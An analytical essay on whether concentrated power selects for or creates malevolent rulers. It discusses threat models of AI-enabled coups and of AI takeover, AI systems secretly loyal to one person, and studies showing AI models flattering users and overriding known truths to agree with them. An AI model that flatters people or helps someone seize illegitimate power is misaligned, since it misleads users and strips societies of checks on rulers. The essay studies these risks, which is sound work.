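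However, the study covers populations rather than their rulers, and it doesn't measure how concentrated power is. A comparison between countries also can't easily show that bad conditions cause high D, since something else could cause both, or people high in D could make a society more corrupt. *Aversive statistical methods explain differences in “dark” publication in PNAS* (Andrew, 2025), a post on a statistics blog, criticizes the study's statistics. Any effect through upbringing would take decades, so it couldn't explain why a sudden seizure of power brought a worse person to the top.

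### The same average, but a different risk

Concentrating power could make disaster more likely even if it had no effect on the average character of the people who hold it. Suppose D has no effect on who wins the contest for power, and 3% of people are dangerous. Roughly that share score very high on the D questionnaire, though nobody knows how many of them would do serious harm if they had the chance.

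If 3% of people are dangerous, a group of 100 who share power equally has a 95% chance (1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup>) of including at least one dangerous person, but practically no chance of having a dangerous majority, so the dangerous members will nearly always be outvoted. A sole ruler has only a 3% chance of being dangerous, but a dangerous one has all the power. On average, dangerous people hold 3% of the power in both cases.

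Dividing power among many rulers is safer than giving it to one only if the others can stop a dangerous ruler from acting. If starting a war takes a majority vote, 100 rulers are much safer than one. But if each of the 100 has a weapon that could destroy a city and can use it without the others' agreement, dividing power is far more dangerous, because at least one of the 100 is almost certainly a dangerous person.

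Concentrating power in fewer hands has little effect on the average D of the winners, but it greatly increases the chance that dangerous people are in control. With *r* = 0.3, about 23 of the top 100 competitors would come from the most malevolent 3% of the population. If those 100 people ruled together, these dangerous members would almost never have a majority. A sole ruler chosen by the same contest would be dangerous about a third of the time.

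Far fewer than 100 people can provide much of this protection. If D doesn't affect who wins the contest, three rulers who decide by majority vote will have a dangerous majority only about 0.26% of the time, compared with 3% for a sole ruler. With five rulers, it is less than 0.03%.

These figures assume that each ruler's character is independent of the others', which is often false. Friends tend to resemble each other, and members of a revolutionary committee have all come through the same contest. If Hayek is right that a dictator wants helpers without principles, the people around a malevolent leader will be unusually willing to go along with him. A group of three rulers may therefore be hardly safer than a single ruler if one of them chose the other two.

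## How could transformative AI change who ends up in control?

Every ruler described so far needed other people. Leopold depended on the armed men he paid in the Congo, and even a dictator with no rivals left needs soldiers and officials to carry out his orders. These people limit what a ruler can do. They also affect who becomes ruler, because a candidate whom nobody will follow is unlikely to take power. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, someone they distrust might be able to take power without them.

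### Power without supporters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power illegitimately. Today, someone who wants to overthrow a government has to persuade soldiers to help, and any of them may refuse. Forethought thinks mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

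A leader has to keep earning people's loyalty, but developers could build AI systems that obey one person. If such systems replaced most soldiers, officials and workers, a leader would no longer need those people's consent. Strikes would lose much of their force because AI could do the strikers' jobs. A new ruler could even replace the supporters who had helped him win power.

Forethought names three groups as most likely to attempt this: heads of state, military officials, and leaders of the companies or government programmes that build the most capable AI systems. All of them already have a great deal of power. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Will MacAskill described the ability to take over as the product of how much intelligence someone can call on and how much power they already have. Taken literally, this means a person with ten times as much power needs only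 a tenth as much help from AI. Nobody can measure either quantity that precisely, but the formula explains why a president or chief executive is a more obvious worry than a clever outsider.

AI that obeys a leader instead of the law would be convenient for that leader, even one with no plans to seize power. Such systems could also arise because it is hard to specify what AI should do when laws, orders and ethics conflict. Forethought expects a lot of pressure against building them, especially in armies and governments. But in two of the invented scenarios in its report, they are introduced without anyone having to be planning a coup at the time. In one, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. In the other, a popular president replaces officials with AI that puts his directives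 first, and the courts let him do it.

Forethought also worries that an AI system might secretly serve one person while appearing to serve an institution, and that a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves, leaving everyone else too weak to check them.

Plenty of historical evidence shows that rulers depend on supporters, but the claim that AI could end this dependence is a forecast. It assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as strategy and weapons development, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought described these capabilities as far beyond those of April 2025, and acknowledged broad disagreement about whether and when they will arrive. Institutions would probably also change at different speeds. MacAskill expects companies to hand work over to AI much faster than governments do, partly because governments worry more about data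 privacy and procurement.

### Who would choose to take over?

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) asks what kind of person would want to seize power if they could. He calls the piece a rough research note and says he is less confident than usual in its conclusions.

Davidson's main point is that we should picture the average person among those who would actually take over, who is probably worse than a randomly chosen human. People vary enormously in how moral they are, and he thinks someone who seized power for himself and a small group might well be a "self-obsessed dark-triad kind of person". He also worries that such a person might do terrible things out of revenge or sadism.

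Davidson compares this person with an AI system that takes power for itself. He expects future AI systems to have better values than humans on average, but he is much less certain what those values will be. This matters because an AI that seized power would not be average either. If AI values vary more widely than human values, the systems that seize power could be worse than the humans who do, even if the average AI is better. Davidson still leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse, partly because he expects humans to make far more serious mistakes. One commenter in the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* leaned the other way after reading the same arguments.

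Davidson says that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how strongly they feel bound to cooperate and to respect the law, property and other people's freedom, and less on their long-term goals. This corrects the graph he first uses to illustrate the argument, in which anyone whose values are bad enough seizes power.

A person can sincerely want everyone to be happy and still be ready to break any law to bring that about. A takeover therefore selects directly for readiness to override other people, and for malevolence only to the extent that the two go together. They probably do, given what D measures, but a takeover would also favor an idealist with no respect for rules.

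The strength of the effect also depends on how hard it is to take over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readiness to seize power follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.5 with D. If taking over is so hard that only the readiest 2% of people would try, they will average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in D. If AI makes it easy enough that 16% would try, the average falls to about 0.8, because the larger group includes more people with ordinary levels of D.

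That is not very reassuring, because easier takeovers would also be more likely. If 20 people who resemble the general population were in a position to take over, the chance that at least one would try would be 33% in the difficult case and 97% in the easy one. The 2% who would try even in the difficult case would also be willing in the easy one, and they might well act first.

AI might make cautious people more willing to try to seize power. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill says that almost nobody would accept a coin toss between dying and having the best possible life. A plotter who expects death or prison if he fails faces a similar gamble, which should deter nearly everyone except the reckless, desperate and fanatical. If exclusive access to AI made success almost certain, a careful person could consider trying too. Forethought also suggests that leaders might only consider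 seizing power if they see a clear opportunity.

People who have a chance to seize power don't always try. MacAskill points out that the United States could have tried to dominate the world after the Second World War, when it had a nuclear advantage, and chose not to. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that trying would have required a lot of violence. The example is therefore only weak evidence about what a leader would do if he could take over without bloodshed. It also concerns a democratic government, in which many people would have had to agree, rather than one person whose machines obeyed him.

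MacAskill thinks that putting off decisions about humanity's long-term future could let wiser people make them, but that it also gives power-seeking individuals longer to gain all the power. The longer the delay, the more people will have a chance to do this, and only one of them has to be willing.

Davidson offers no data on the people who would seize power. The evidence that people with dark traits want power more than others do supports his view about the direction of the effect, but its size is a matter of judgement. MacAskill and Davidson are colleagues at Forethought, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Another commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* observed that no human has ever had as much power as Davidson describes.

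### Does taking over with AI reward different qualities?

The dictators whom Althaus and Baumann describe had to outmanoeuvre rivals and get many people to follow or fear them. Someone who took over with AI might need less political skill and less will to dominate others. He might instead need to understand the technology earlier than other people and appreciate how much was at stake. Those qualities have no obvious connection with cruelty. If they decided who took control, past dictators would be a poor guide, and the winner might be no worse than an average person.

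"No worse than average" is the right standard for this argument. An AI-enabled dictator would very probably have worse values than an ideal ruler, but so would almost anyone. Average human values may not be very good, since many people care little about strangers. Showing that such takeovers select for malevolence requires comparing the winner with an ordinary person. Whether they would put worse people in charge depends instead on who would otherwise have governed. If politicians are already somewhat more malevolent than the public, the winner could be worse than most citizens but no worse than the leaders he replaced.

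One of the invented scenarios in Forethought's report fits this view fairly well. Dr Nathan Reeves runs a centralised American AI project and fears that defence officials will turn his technology into weapons. He makes the systems loyal to him personally and takes power when the president tries to escalate a conflict with another country, promising a "more rational governance structure". Reeves is arrogant and dishonest, but he need not be callous for the story to work, since he could be frightened and trust himself more than he trusts anyone else.

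MacAskill describes a way to gain power that requires even less cruelty. A country with a temporary lead in technology could claim unowned resources in space and use them to make its lead permanent without attacking anyone. A leader who would never order a massacre might readily approve such a plan.

These examples make it plausible that AI would change which qualities help people win. But even if technical foresight determined who *could* take over, that person would still have to choose to do it, and Davidson's argument is about this choice. Many people might understand the technology well enough, and those who used it to rule everyone else would probably have less respect for other people's freedom than those who didn't. The change in which qualities help people win therefore weakens the case for expecting a malevolent winner but doesn't remove it.

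A takeover might also need more manoeuvring than it seems, because anyone who wants to do without other people first has to get control of the AI systems that would replace them. In a company or government, this could mean persuading colleagues to give up access, winning an argument over whose orders the AI should follow, or hiding his intentions. Someone Machiavellian would probably be good at all of these.

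AI could also supply skills that a would-be ruler lacks. Forethought expects advanced systems to give excellent advice on political strategy and propaganda. Some of the impulsive, callous people who now fail to gain power might do much better if they followed this advice. It would also help people who are shy or unpersuasive but not malevolent, and it is hard to say which group would benefit more. Still, AI could weaken one of the few obstacles that now hold back the most reckless malevolent people.

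The arrival of transformative AI would probably also be turbulent, and the research on revolutions suggests that narcissistic and ruthless people may do better in turbulent times. MacAskill asks people to imagine a century of technological progress in ten years. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Leaders would have less time to consult others, which might favour people who dislike doing so.

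Applying this research to AI takes some guesswork. Ruthless people do well in revolutions perhaps partly because frightened followers want a strong leader, or because rivals are killing each other. If AI made followers unnecessary, their preferences would matter less. Turbulence is therefore most likely to favour ruthless people early on, while human supporters still decide who gets to control the AI.

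### Heads of AI companies

How much a person's character affects their rise to power depends on whose approval they need. For the head of an AI company, this includes investors, the board and the staff. Evidence from ordinary careers suggests that companies don't select strongly for malevolence, but don't filter it out either. A founder may never have gone through a promotion process.

Few companies lead AI development. As of April 2025, according to Forethought, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever had the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. Forethought expected the number of leading projects to fall further, partly because costs were rising. One estimate put the cost of the largest training run at over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A company whose AI could do AI research might also pull far ahead of its competitors, and governments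 might merge projects for security. MacAskill thinks the project that builds AI as capable as humans could in practice become a world government that nobody had voted for.

Access to AI can also narrow within a company, so the number of companies understates how concentrated it is. In 2025 many employees could use versions of their company's AI with few safety restrictions, and the public got more restricted versions some months later. Forethought expects companies to limit even their own staff's access as their systems become more dangerous. A chief executive could ask for an exception, arguing that it would make him more productive, and employees would find it hard to stop him. In 2025 companies didn't have to disclose publicly what their internal systems could do, so outsiders might not know how much power he had gained.

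As long as AI companies need human researchers, those researchers are an important check on their leaders, because they see the leaders at work and can leave for a competitor. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin puts the number of relevant researchers at a few thousand, or perhaps 10,000 at most. He and MacAskill point out that these people are working hard to automate their own jobs, and will lose their influence if they succeed. This is a prediction rather than a finding, but the logic is simple, since a threat to resign matters only if the company needs the person making it.

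An AI system could do part of the researchers' job by objecting. In another interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin gives the example of the head of an AI company who fears that a new product's goals are catastrophically wrong, but asks the company's AI whether to launch it early to keep up with competitors. An honest answer could stop a decent but hurried leader, though it would do less to stop a malevolent one, especially if he could choose an AI that agreed with him.

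### Elected leaders and military commanders

An elected leader has to satisfy a party and the voters before he gets any power, and AI doesn't by itself remove that requirement. The German state elections gave no sign that voters favour malevolent candidates, but voters judge politicians who are still restrained. A leader who behaves well for years may, like some of the Brazilian mayors, be waiting for a better opportunity.

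After an election, officials can check a leader by refusing to carry out illegal orders. In the scenario about the popular president, some officials resign in protest. That would normally make it harder for him to govern, but here it would help him because he wants to replace them with AI anyway. If MacAskill is right that governments adopt AI slowly, this check should last longer in government than in companies. But a head of state might get around the delay by demanding access to a company's systems on grounds of national security.

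Military commanders are mostly chosen by superiors and politicians, who may see only their best side. Bosses sometimes rated managers with psychopathic traits highly, and the same could happen with commanders, although none of the evidence on dark traits in the earlier sections covers military officers. The more important check comes when a commander tries to recruit people for a coup, because he has to reveal his plans to officers and soldiers who know him and can judge whether they want him in charge. If obedient machines replaced those officers and soldiers, he would no longer face that check.

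Forethought argues that this could happen before an army is fully automated, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene. Those coups are evidence that a plotter doesn't need most of the army, but it is much less certain that armies would let machines act without human approval, since they have their own good reasons to be cautious.

### Gaining control without a coup

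Someone could also end up in control without deciding to seize power. MacAskill imagines leaders who want to keep power for only ten years, until a dangerous period is over, but then keep it for another fifty. Davidson's argument applies least to the beginning of this process, because the leader may have accepted emergency powers reluctantly and lawfully.

But selection can happen later, when leaders are due to give the powers back. Suppose 100 leaders have emergency powers and 10 of them are callous. Each time the powers are due to expire, 90% of the callous leaders who still have them keep them, but only half of the others do. Even if no leader becomes more callous, the callous share of those still holding the powers rises from 10% to 17% after the first deadline and 39% after the third.

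AI could strengthen or weaken this kind of selection. It would be stronger if AI made it easy to ignore a deadline, since only a leader's conscience would then make him step down. It would be weaker if the emergency really continued, because even conscientious leaders would have a good reason to stay.

Existing dictators could also gain control through faster economic growth. MacAskill suggests that authoritarian countries might grow faster in an economy run by AI and robots, because their rulers can force people to consume less and invest more, and can ignore environmental rules that slow construction. He cites Stalin's rapid building of factories as a precedent for the high investment, but it's a guess that the same advantage would carry over to an AI economy.

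If such a country came to dominate the others, its ruler would not need to stage a coup or understand AI better than anyone else, because he would have won power years earlier, in a brutal struggle with rivals. If Hayek was right about who tends to win such struggles, AI would greatly extend the power of someone likely to be ruthless.

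## Would a ruler made secure by AI become better or worse?

A ruler who no longer needs soldiers and officials because of AI has less reason to fear them. If fear made earlier rulers cruel, AI might make the next one kinder, but if fear restrained them, AI might make him worse. In 2026 Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, and a pseudonymous writer called cousin_it debated which is more likely. They exchanged and revised drafts for about a month, and after some ten rounds they still disagreed and published what they had written.

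Both imagine an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, that reliably obeys one person. They would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, at least for now, or that it acted on good values instead of one person's orders. They disagree about how bad it would be if one person did control it.

### Herd's case for secure power

Lord Acton thought that absolute power corrupts absolutely. Herd replies in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) that nobody has ever had absolute power. Rivals could overthrow even the strongest rulers, who often risked torture and death for themselves and their families if they fell. He thinks that competition and fear made rulers worse, and that people blamed power because it usually brought more of both.

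Experiments give some support to the idea that secure leaders behave better. In Maner and Mead's experiments, leaders motivated by dominance sabotaged their groups only when they could lose their position. But in the money games, leaders with nothing to fear still took more when they had more power, so greed can make a leader behave badly even without fear.

Herd expects superintelligence to deal with greed too, because a ruler could be generous while giving up almost nothing. Leopold wanted rubber and needed the Congolese to collect it. A ruler whose machines produced everything would gain nothing by forcing people to work, and he would need only a little goodwill to give the single instruction that would make his subjects richer than kings.

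A simple model shows how a little goodwill could be enough to make a very rich ruler generous. Suppose he cares a thousandth as much about a stranger's well-being as about his own, and that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who has twice as much money. Giving a dollar to a person who has $10,000 then makes sense to him only once he has more than $10 million. Beyond that, he'll keep giving until the stranger has a thousandth of what he has. But if he doesn't care about strangers at all, no amount of wealth will make him generous, and if he wants them to suffer, more wealth only gives him more ways to hurt them.

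The model probably overestimates how generous the rich are. Many people with far more than $10 million give little to people with far less than $10,000. Either they care much less about strangers than the model assumes, or they keep finding uses for more money. In the online discussion, cousin_it similarly argued that easily preventable homelessness would be less common if people were good enough by nature. Herd thinks that even 1% of a superintelligent economy would give people more material well-being than they have ever had.

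Herd also blames much of the harm under dictators on bad information. One of his examples is a regional party chief who assured the Soviet leader Khrushchev that he could triple meat production. The chief had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production in later years. An honest superintelligence could have warned Khrushchev that the plan would fail.

In the last part of his argument, Herd calls people "basically good" if they wish others more good than ill, and he thinks this includes nearly everyone, even most psychopaths. He expects such a person to become better if given decades or centuries of safety, an honest adviser and critics to argue with. He says secure power "purifies" people, meaning that reflection makes their beliefs and values more coherent. He accepts that this is very good if a person's values are good on balance and very bad if they aren't.

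That sounds more like power revealing character than improving it. Becoming more consistent also doesn't always make someone kinder. A man who loves his own nation and feels vaguely friendly towards foreigners could make his values more consistent by caring about everyone, or by deciding that foreigners don't matter.

Davidson makes a more limited version of the argument, although he worries that a human takeover would select for dark traits. He notes that people with these traits often do harm because it is useful to them, and that someone who already leads the world and has abundant technology has less use for it. A ruler might therefore act more morally once he had secured his power, even if his character stayed the same. Herd also claims that the ruler would become a better person. This is harder to support, because dark traits seem fairly stable over a lifetime and nobody has observed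 how a person changes over centuries.

Herd gives a 90–99% chance of good or very good outcomes if one person gains control of superintelligence and keeps it for as long as they want. He puts the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10% if that person is one of those most likely to gain control. These are personal judgements, and he says he has spent limited time on the topic and that his guesses are as unreliable as the intuitions he criticises. His main historical example is serfdom in imperial Russia, where he thinks greed caused far more suffering than sadism, but he says everything he knows about the period came from asking two AI models.

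### cousin_it's case against it

cousin_it also starts from history, where he thinks subjects have usually fared worse under rulers with more absolute and less accountable power. Leopold is one of his examples.

Herd answers that an AI-assisted ruler wouldn't need anyone's labour. cousin_it points out that the early United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans either, and this did not protect them. Herd replies that the Americans wanted their land, and that a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't have to take anything from anyone. This is a fair reply as long as the ruler has more of everything than he can use, but land in a particular place stays scarce however rich he gets.

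cousin_it then considers a ruler so rich that he could easily spare something for his favourite creatures. Nothing guarantees that humans would be his favourites. He might create new beings that he liked better, or keep some people and discard the rest. Even a ruler who wanted to help everyone might do it according to his own religion or ideology, for instance by forcing gay people into conversion therapy, and nobody could stop him. Such a ruler need not be malevolent at all. He could care deeply about people and be wrong about what is good for them.

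cousin_it expects that if several rulers each had a superintelligence, the ones who cared least about ordinary people would win, because helping people uses resources that a rival would spend on competing. Herd agrees that such a contest would be dangerous, and sees that as a reason to prefer a single ruler.

Herd and cousin_it disagree most about the alternative to a single ruler, in which many people have AI capable of inventing new weapons. Herd fears that somebody vicious would eventually build a weapon that nobody could defend against. cousin_it thinks that defences would improve as fast as weapons, and that ordinary people could use their own AI to resist those in power. If he is right, there is little practical reason to accept a single ruler, even if secure power improves people.

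### Why a secure ruler might not reflect

Several commenters on the debate accepted that the ruler would be safe and comfortable but doubted that this would make him wiser. One argued that moral progress often comes from hard work and unpleasant feelings, which most people don't choose for themselves. A ruler who could have any pleasure might put off examining his conscience forever. The commenter compared him to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces no challenge unless he asks for one.

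Herd expects other people to challenge the ruler, who will hear himself called "a tyrant, a child, and a buffoon" and will almost certainly ask his AI whether his critics have a point. But he will hear the criticism only if he lets people speak and doesn't have the AI filter it out. An elected leader who ignores criticism may lose his job, and a company that ignores it may lose customers. This ruler would lose nothing, so criticism would improve him only if he already wanted to hear it.

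Another commenter observed that many people are already physically safe and still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might control culture and opinion to protect his reputation. Herd conceded this would be a real motive, but thought it much weaker than a ruler's fear that rivals will torture his family. Herd also suggested that the easiest way to win people's approval is to give them good lives.

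A ruler with superintelligence could have it make everyone think highly of him. Herd raised this possibility and said that it needn't be very harmful, although in his essay he lists mind control among the main risks and calls it intuitively evil. The ruler would also have trouble knowing whether any of the admiration was real, and he could feel despised just because he had stopped believing in it. If the experiment on power without status is a guide, people who have power and feel despised are more inclined to humiliate others.

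The ruler may also rule out later doubts before he starts to reflect. Suppose that each year he has a 2% chance of starting to think seriously about how he rules, and a 6% chance of ordering something that prevents later doubts, such as a change to his own mind or to his AI. He would then reflect first only about a quarter of the time, and giving him ten thousand years instead of a hundred would make almost no difference.

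Herd thinks people with secure power would rarely bind themselves in this way, because it would mean giving up freedom. That seems right for a ruler considering a vow never to change his mind, but it's less convincing for small conveniences that turn out to be permanent. A ruler who told his AI to stop bringing him upsetting news might not think he was giving up any freedom, and afterwards he would hear of no reason to reverse the order.

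Reflection might also lead a ruler to conclusions Herd doesn't expect. Herd predicts that most people would come to want everyone to be free and well off, while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects. One commenter found this far too specific and suspected him of assuming that other people think as he does. An AI adviser could as easily persuade the ruler, perhaps correctly, that he'd be happier as a Confucian or a Scientologist.

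### Would the adviser be honest?

Much of Herd's argument depends on the AI telling the ruler the truth. cousin_it thinks no ruler would accept an AI that second-guesses him, and points to what he describes as the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict the government in any way. But that demand is evidence that governments want obedience, which is different from flattery. A general may want a weapon that fires on command and also a frank report on whether it hit.

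Herd admits that current AI is highly sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. He doesn't expect this to last, because a system capable of superhuman strategy has to be very good at telling truth from imagination. A ruler would then get flattery only if he asked for it, and he would remember having asked.

But an AI system can have learned the truth and still not give it. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) examined what happens inside language models when a user states a wrong opinion. The opinion suppressed what the models had learned, so they gave wrong answers. It made little difference whether the user claimed to be an expert. This evidence suggests that a ruler's rank wouldn't get him more flattery than other users get, but he would still get plenty. The models agreed less when the opinion belonged to someone else, so a ruler who wanted a frank answer might do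 better to present his plan as another person's.

Flattery also varies widely by subject. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry. On moral reasoning, the figures were 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Part of the gap between subjects may arise because it is harder to say how much praise a moral argument deserves. Still, the gap casts doubt on the idea that greater ability will cure sycophancy. A failed experiment exposes a wrong answer in chemistry, but there is no comparable test when an adviser tells a ruler that his purge was merciful. If the pattern continued, he could have an adviser that was almost always right about factories and, for that reason, trust what it told him about himself.

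The best evidence on what flattery does to people comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They tested 11 AI models on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. Across all their tests, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did.

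They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. Two of the experiments had already appeared in a 2025 preprint. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who got endorsement rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 50% of the letters written after endorsement contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 75% of those written without it.

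These experiments are limited evidence about rulers. The conflicts were minor, and the participants talked to the AI only once. A ruler would have such conversations every day for years, which could strengthen the effect or make him tire of them. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving AI making people humbler.

People preferred the flattering AI, which is the most important finding for Herd's argument. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They often described it as "objective" or "fair". A ruler choosing between two advisers could therefore pick the flatterer because it seemed wiser, without ever asking for flattery. Flattery also had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective, and a ruler would have good reason to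 think a superintelligence is objective.

The companies that make AI affect how much it flatters, even with the same underlying model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) found that four models generally flattered users more on their consumer websites than through their developer interfaces. In the most extreme comparison, the odds of a sycophantic response were more than seven times as high on the website. One test gave a model both sides of the same quarrel, each told as if by the user. This is a good test because a model that sides with both contradicts itself, regardless of who was right. DeepSeek was a large exception to the general pattern here. It told both sides that they were not at fault in 43% of cases on its website and in 82.3% through the developer interface.

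The study doesn't show which features of the websites caused the difference, but Klem and Peters suspect the cause was instructions that make a product warm and supportive. The people who set up a ruler's AI would have even stronger reasons to please him. If they guessed what he liked, he wouldn't need to ask for it.

Human courtiers could make this worse. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), five models accepted a false claim more often when several authorities endorsed it than when only one did. If all the ministers repeat the ruler's opinion in their reports, an AI that reads them may mistake the repetition for independent agreement. Herd accepts that leaders tend to collect flatterers, but hopes an objective AI would partly counterbalance them.

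*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) also points out that other people rarely witness an AI's flattery, so they can't correct it. When a courtier compares the ruler to Caesar in front of others, the courtier and the ruler may both notice that someone finds the comparison ridiculous.

None of these studies tested anything close to superintelligence, and developers may well solve the problem before anyone builds it. They would still have to give the ruler an honest system, and he would have to keep it honest. Herd is inconsistent about this. In the main text he thinks the sort of person who would seize control is unlikely to deceive himself deliberately. In a footnote he writes that people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this will lead rulers to tell their AI explicitly to be sycophantic.

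### Ordinary rulers and sadistic ones

The argument works best for a ruler with fairly ordinary feelings who did harm because he was afraid, misinformed or short of resources. Security, knowledge and abundance would remove those reasons, and he might well release his prisoners and feed everyone.

It works less well for an indifferent ruler. One critic of Herd's essay objected that someone who hurts others for a trivial gain is just an ordinary evil person, and that taking away the gain doesn't make him good. Herd replied that profit would no longer be a motive. That would prevent a lot of harm, but people want other things too. A ruler might want a valley because he likes the view, and if he cares almost nothing about the people who live there, a passing wish is enough reason to evict them. Abundance lets him give them a better house elsewhere at no real cost, but he will do so only if he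 thinks of it.

Even a ruler who is kind to most people might take revenge on his enemies. Anyone who has fought his way to power has some, and AI could help him find them all. Herd doubts that people can hold grudges for centuries, but his forecast is mostly about the long run. He accepts that the transition might be rough, and even if a ruler forgave everyone after fifty years, that would be too late for many of his victims.

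Security removes the last restraints on a sadist. Past dictators had to avoid frightening their guards and generals so badly that killing the ruler seemed safer than serving him. They also died, and sometimes a milder successor followed, as Khrushchev followed Stalin. A sadist with a loyal superintelligence would have no guards to fear, and if it could also stop him from ageing, he might never have a successor. Herd agrees that no amount of safety or information would improve such a person.

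His estimate of 1–10% is therefore the most important number in the argument. It depends heavily on which traits help someone win control, because in the earlier calculation even a fairly weak link between D and success greatly raised the chance of a dangerous sole winner.

A small risk of a very bad outcome can also outweigh a large chance of a good one. If the risk is 5% and every other outcome is good, the two balance when the very bad outcome is 19 times as bad as a good one is good. If the risk is 10%, they balance at nine times as bad. People who give great weight to extreme suffering will think that centuries of rule by a sadist could easily be that bad.

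Herd thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, because a single horrible member would be less likely to get full control. This fits the earlier calculation about three or five rulers, and it weakens the case for concentrating power as far as possible. But the group would be somewhat less secure than a single ruler, since its members could start to fear each other.

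### What the argument needs

Secure power can improve a ruler only if he also feels secure. Someone who spent twenty years outwitting rivals may keep seeing plots after his rivals are gone. He would also depend completely on one AI system, and might reasonably worry about the engineers who could alter it, at least until he had replaced them with AI too. He would have fewer people to fear than Stalin did, but he might fear those few just as much.

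The argument also requires that his earlier bad behaviour came mainly from fear, scarcity or ignorance, and that he cares at least a little about people he'll never meet. These conditions are plausible for many people, though not for everyone. It also depends on an adviser that is honest about morality as well as facts, and on the ruler listening to it before he does anything irreversible. Current evidence on sycophancy gives reason to doubt that the adviser would be honest, and there is no evidence about how a person would behave with unlimited power over his own mind.

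If there are five such requirements, each independent and 90% likely to hold, all five will hold 59% of the time. For a 90% chance that all five hold, each would have to be about 98% likely. The requirements are probably related, because a person who cares about strangers is also more likely to listen to criticism. A ruler could also govern well without meeting all of them, for instance if he ignored his adviser but happened to have good values from the start. The chance of a good outcome could therefore be well above 59%, but being 90–99% confident of one would require much stronger evidence than anyone has for most of these requirements.

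## Which safeguards work against bad selection, and which against corruption in office?

People who want less harm from the powerful can try to choose better leaders or to restrain the ones they have. In the invented example of the bribable ministers, 30% would take a bribe. Selection accounted for 8 of those percentage points and holding office for 12. Choosing ministers no worse than ordinary citizens would cut the rate to 22%, if holding office adds 12 points whoever the minister is. Keeping the same ministers but removing the whole effect of office would cut it to 18%.

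The remedies for bad selection and for corruption in office overlap. If power only frees people to act on a harmful disposition they already had, a good enough test could keep them out of office, and an auditor could stop them from acting on it once they were in. But a test before the election can't help if power changes a decent person afterwards. Restraints can work in either case, unless the leader can remove them.

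### Testing candidates for malevolence

Althaus and Baumann propose developing measures of malevolence that are hard to manipulate, and using them to screen candidates for positions such as head of government or chief executive. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, suggests in its short profile *Risks from malevolent actors* that non-malevolence could become a condition of holding political office, but says it knows of very little work on the topic.

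Althaus and Baumann think that even if nobody could fake a test, people would also have to trust its accuracy and expect political leaders to take it. A trusted result could turn private suspicions into common knowledge, so that everyone who distrusted a candidate would know that others did too, which matters when opposing him alone is dangerous.

They compare such a test to a top-secret security clearance, for which investigators interview a person's former spouses and neighbours and review psychiatric records. People accept this intrusion because the stakes are high. But companies and parties may not want to screen out a ruthless leader who negotiates well or wins votes.

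No test for dangerous candidates has a known accuracy, but suppose one catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. If 30 of 1,000 candidates are dangerous, the test flags 24 of them and 97 of the other 970. Of the 879 who pass, 6 are dangerous, so screening lowers the dangerous share from 3% to about 0.7%.

That is a large improvement, but 97 of the 121 people who fail the test, or four in five, are harmless. A country with plenty of candidates for prime minister might accept that, though it could lose some of its best ones. But it could not fairly treat a failed test as proof that someone is a psychopath.

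Failing the test would be stronger evidence that a contender is dangerous if the contest attracted worse people. If a third of the contenders were dangerous, 80% of those who failed would be dangerous, but so would 10% of those who passed.

The benefit shrinks quickly if some people can fool the test. If half of the 30 dangerous candidates can do so, and the test flags them no more often than it flags harmless people, about 1.9% of those who pass are dangerous, and most of them are people who can fool the test. Althaus and Baumann consider self-controlled, strategic people the most dangerous kind, so a test that caught only clumsy deceivers could create a false sense of security.

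Governments could also abuse the test by branding their opponents as psychopaths, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge. A government might not need to falsify a result. If it made a harmless rival take the test five times, and the errors were independent, the rival would have a 41% chance of failing at least once.

Another objection is that it's unfair to exclude people for a trait they can't change rather than for something they have done. Althaus and Baumann reply that employers already select for traits such as intelligence. That is true, but failing to get a job for lack of ability is less damaging than being officially labeled malevolent.

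### Choosing leaders partly by lot

Choosing officials by lottery doesn't require anyone to detect malevolence, and a candidate's charm or ruthlessness can't affect an honest draw. Classical Athens filled many public offices this way. In 1718 the University of Basel started appointing professors partly by lottery, because powerful families had been interfering. If more than three candidates were suitable, the professors split into three groups, each group nominated one candidate by secret vote, and a lottery decided among the three.

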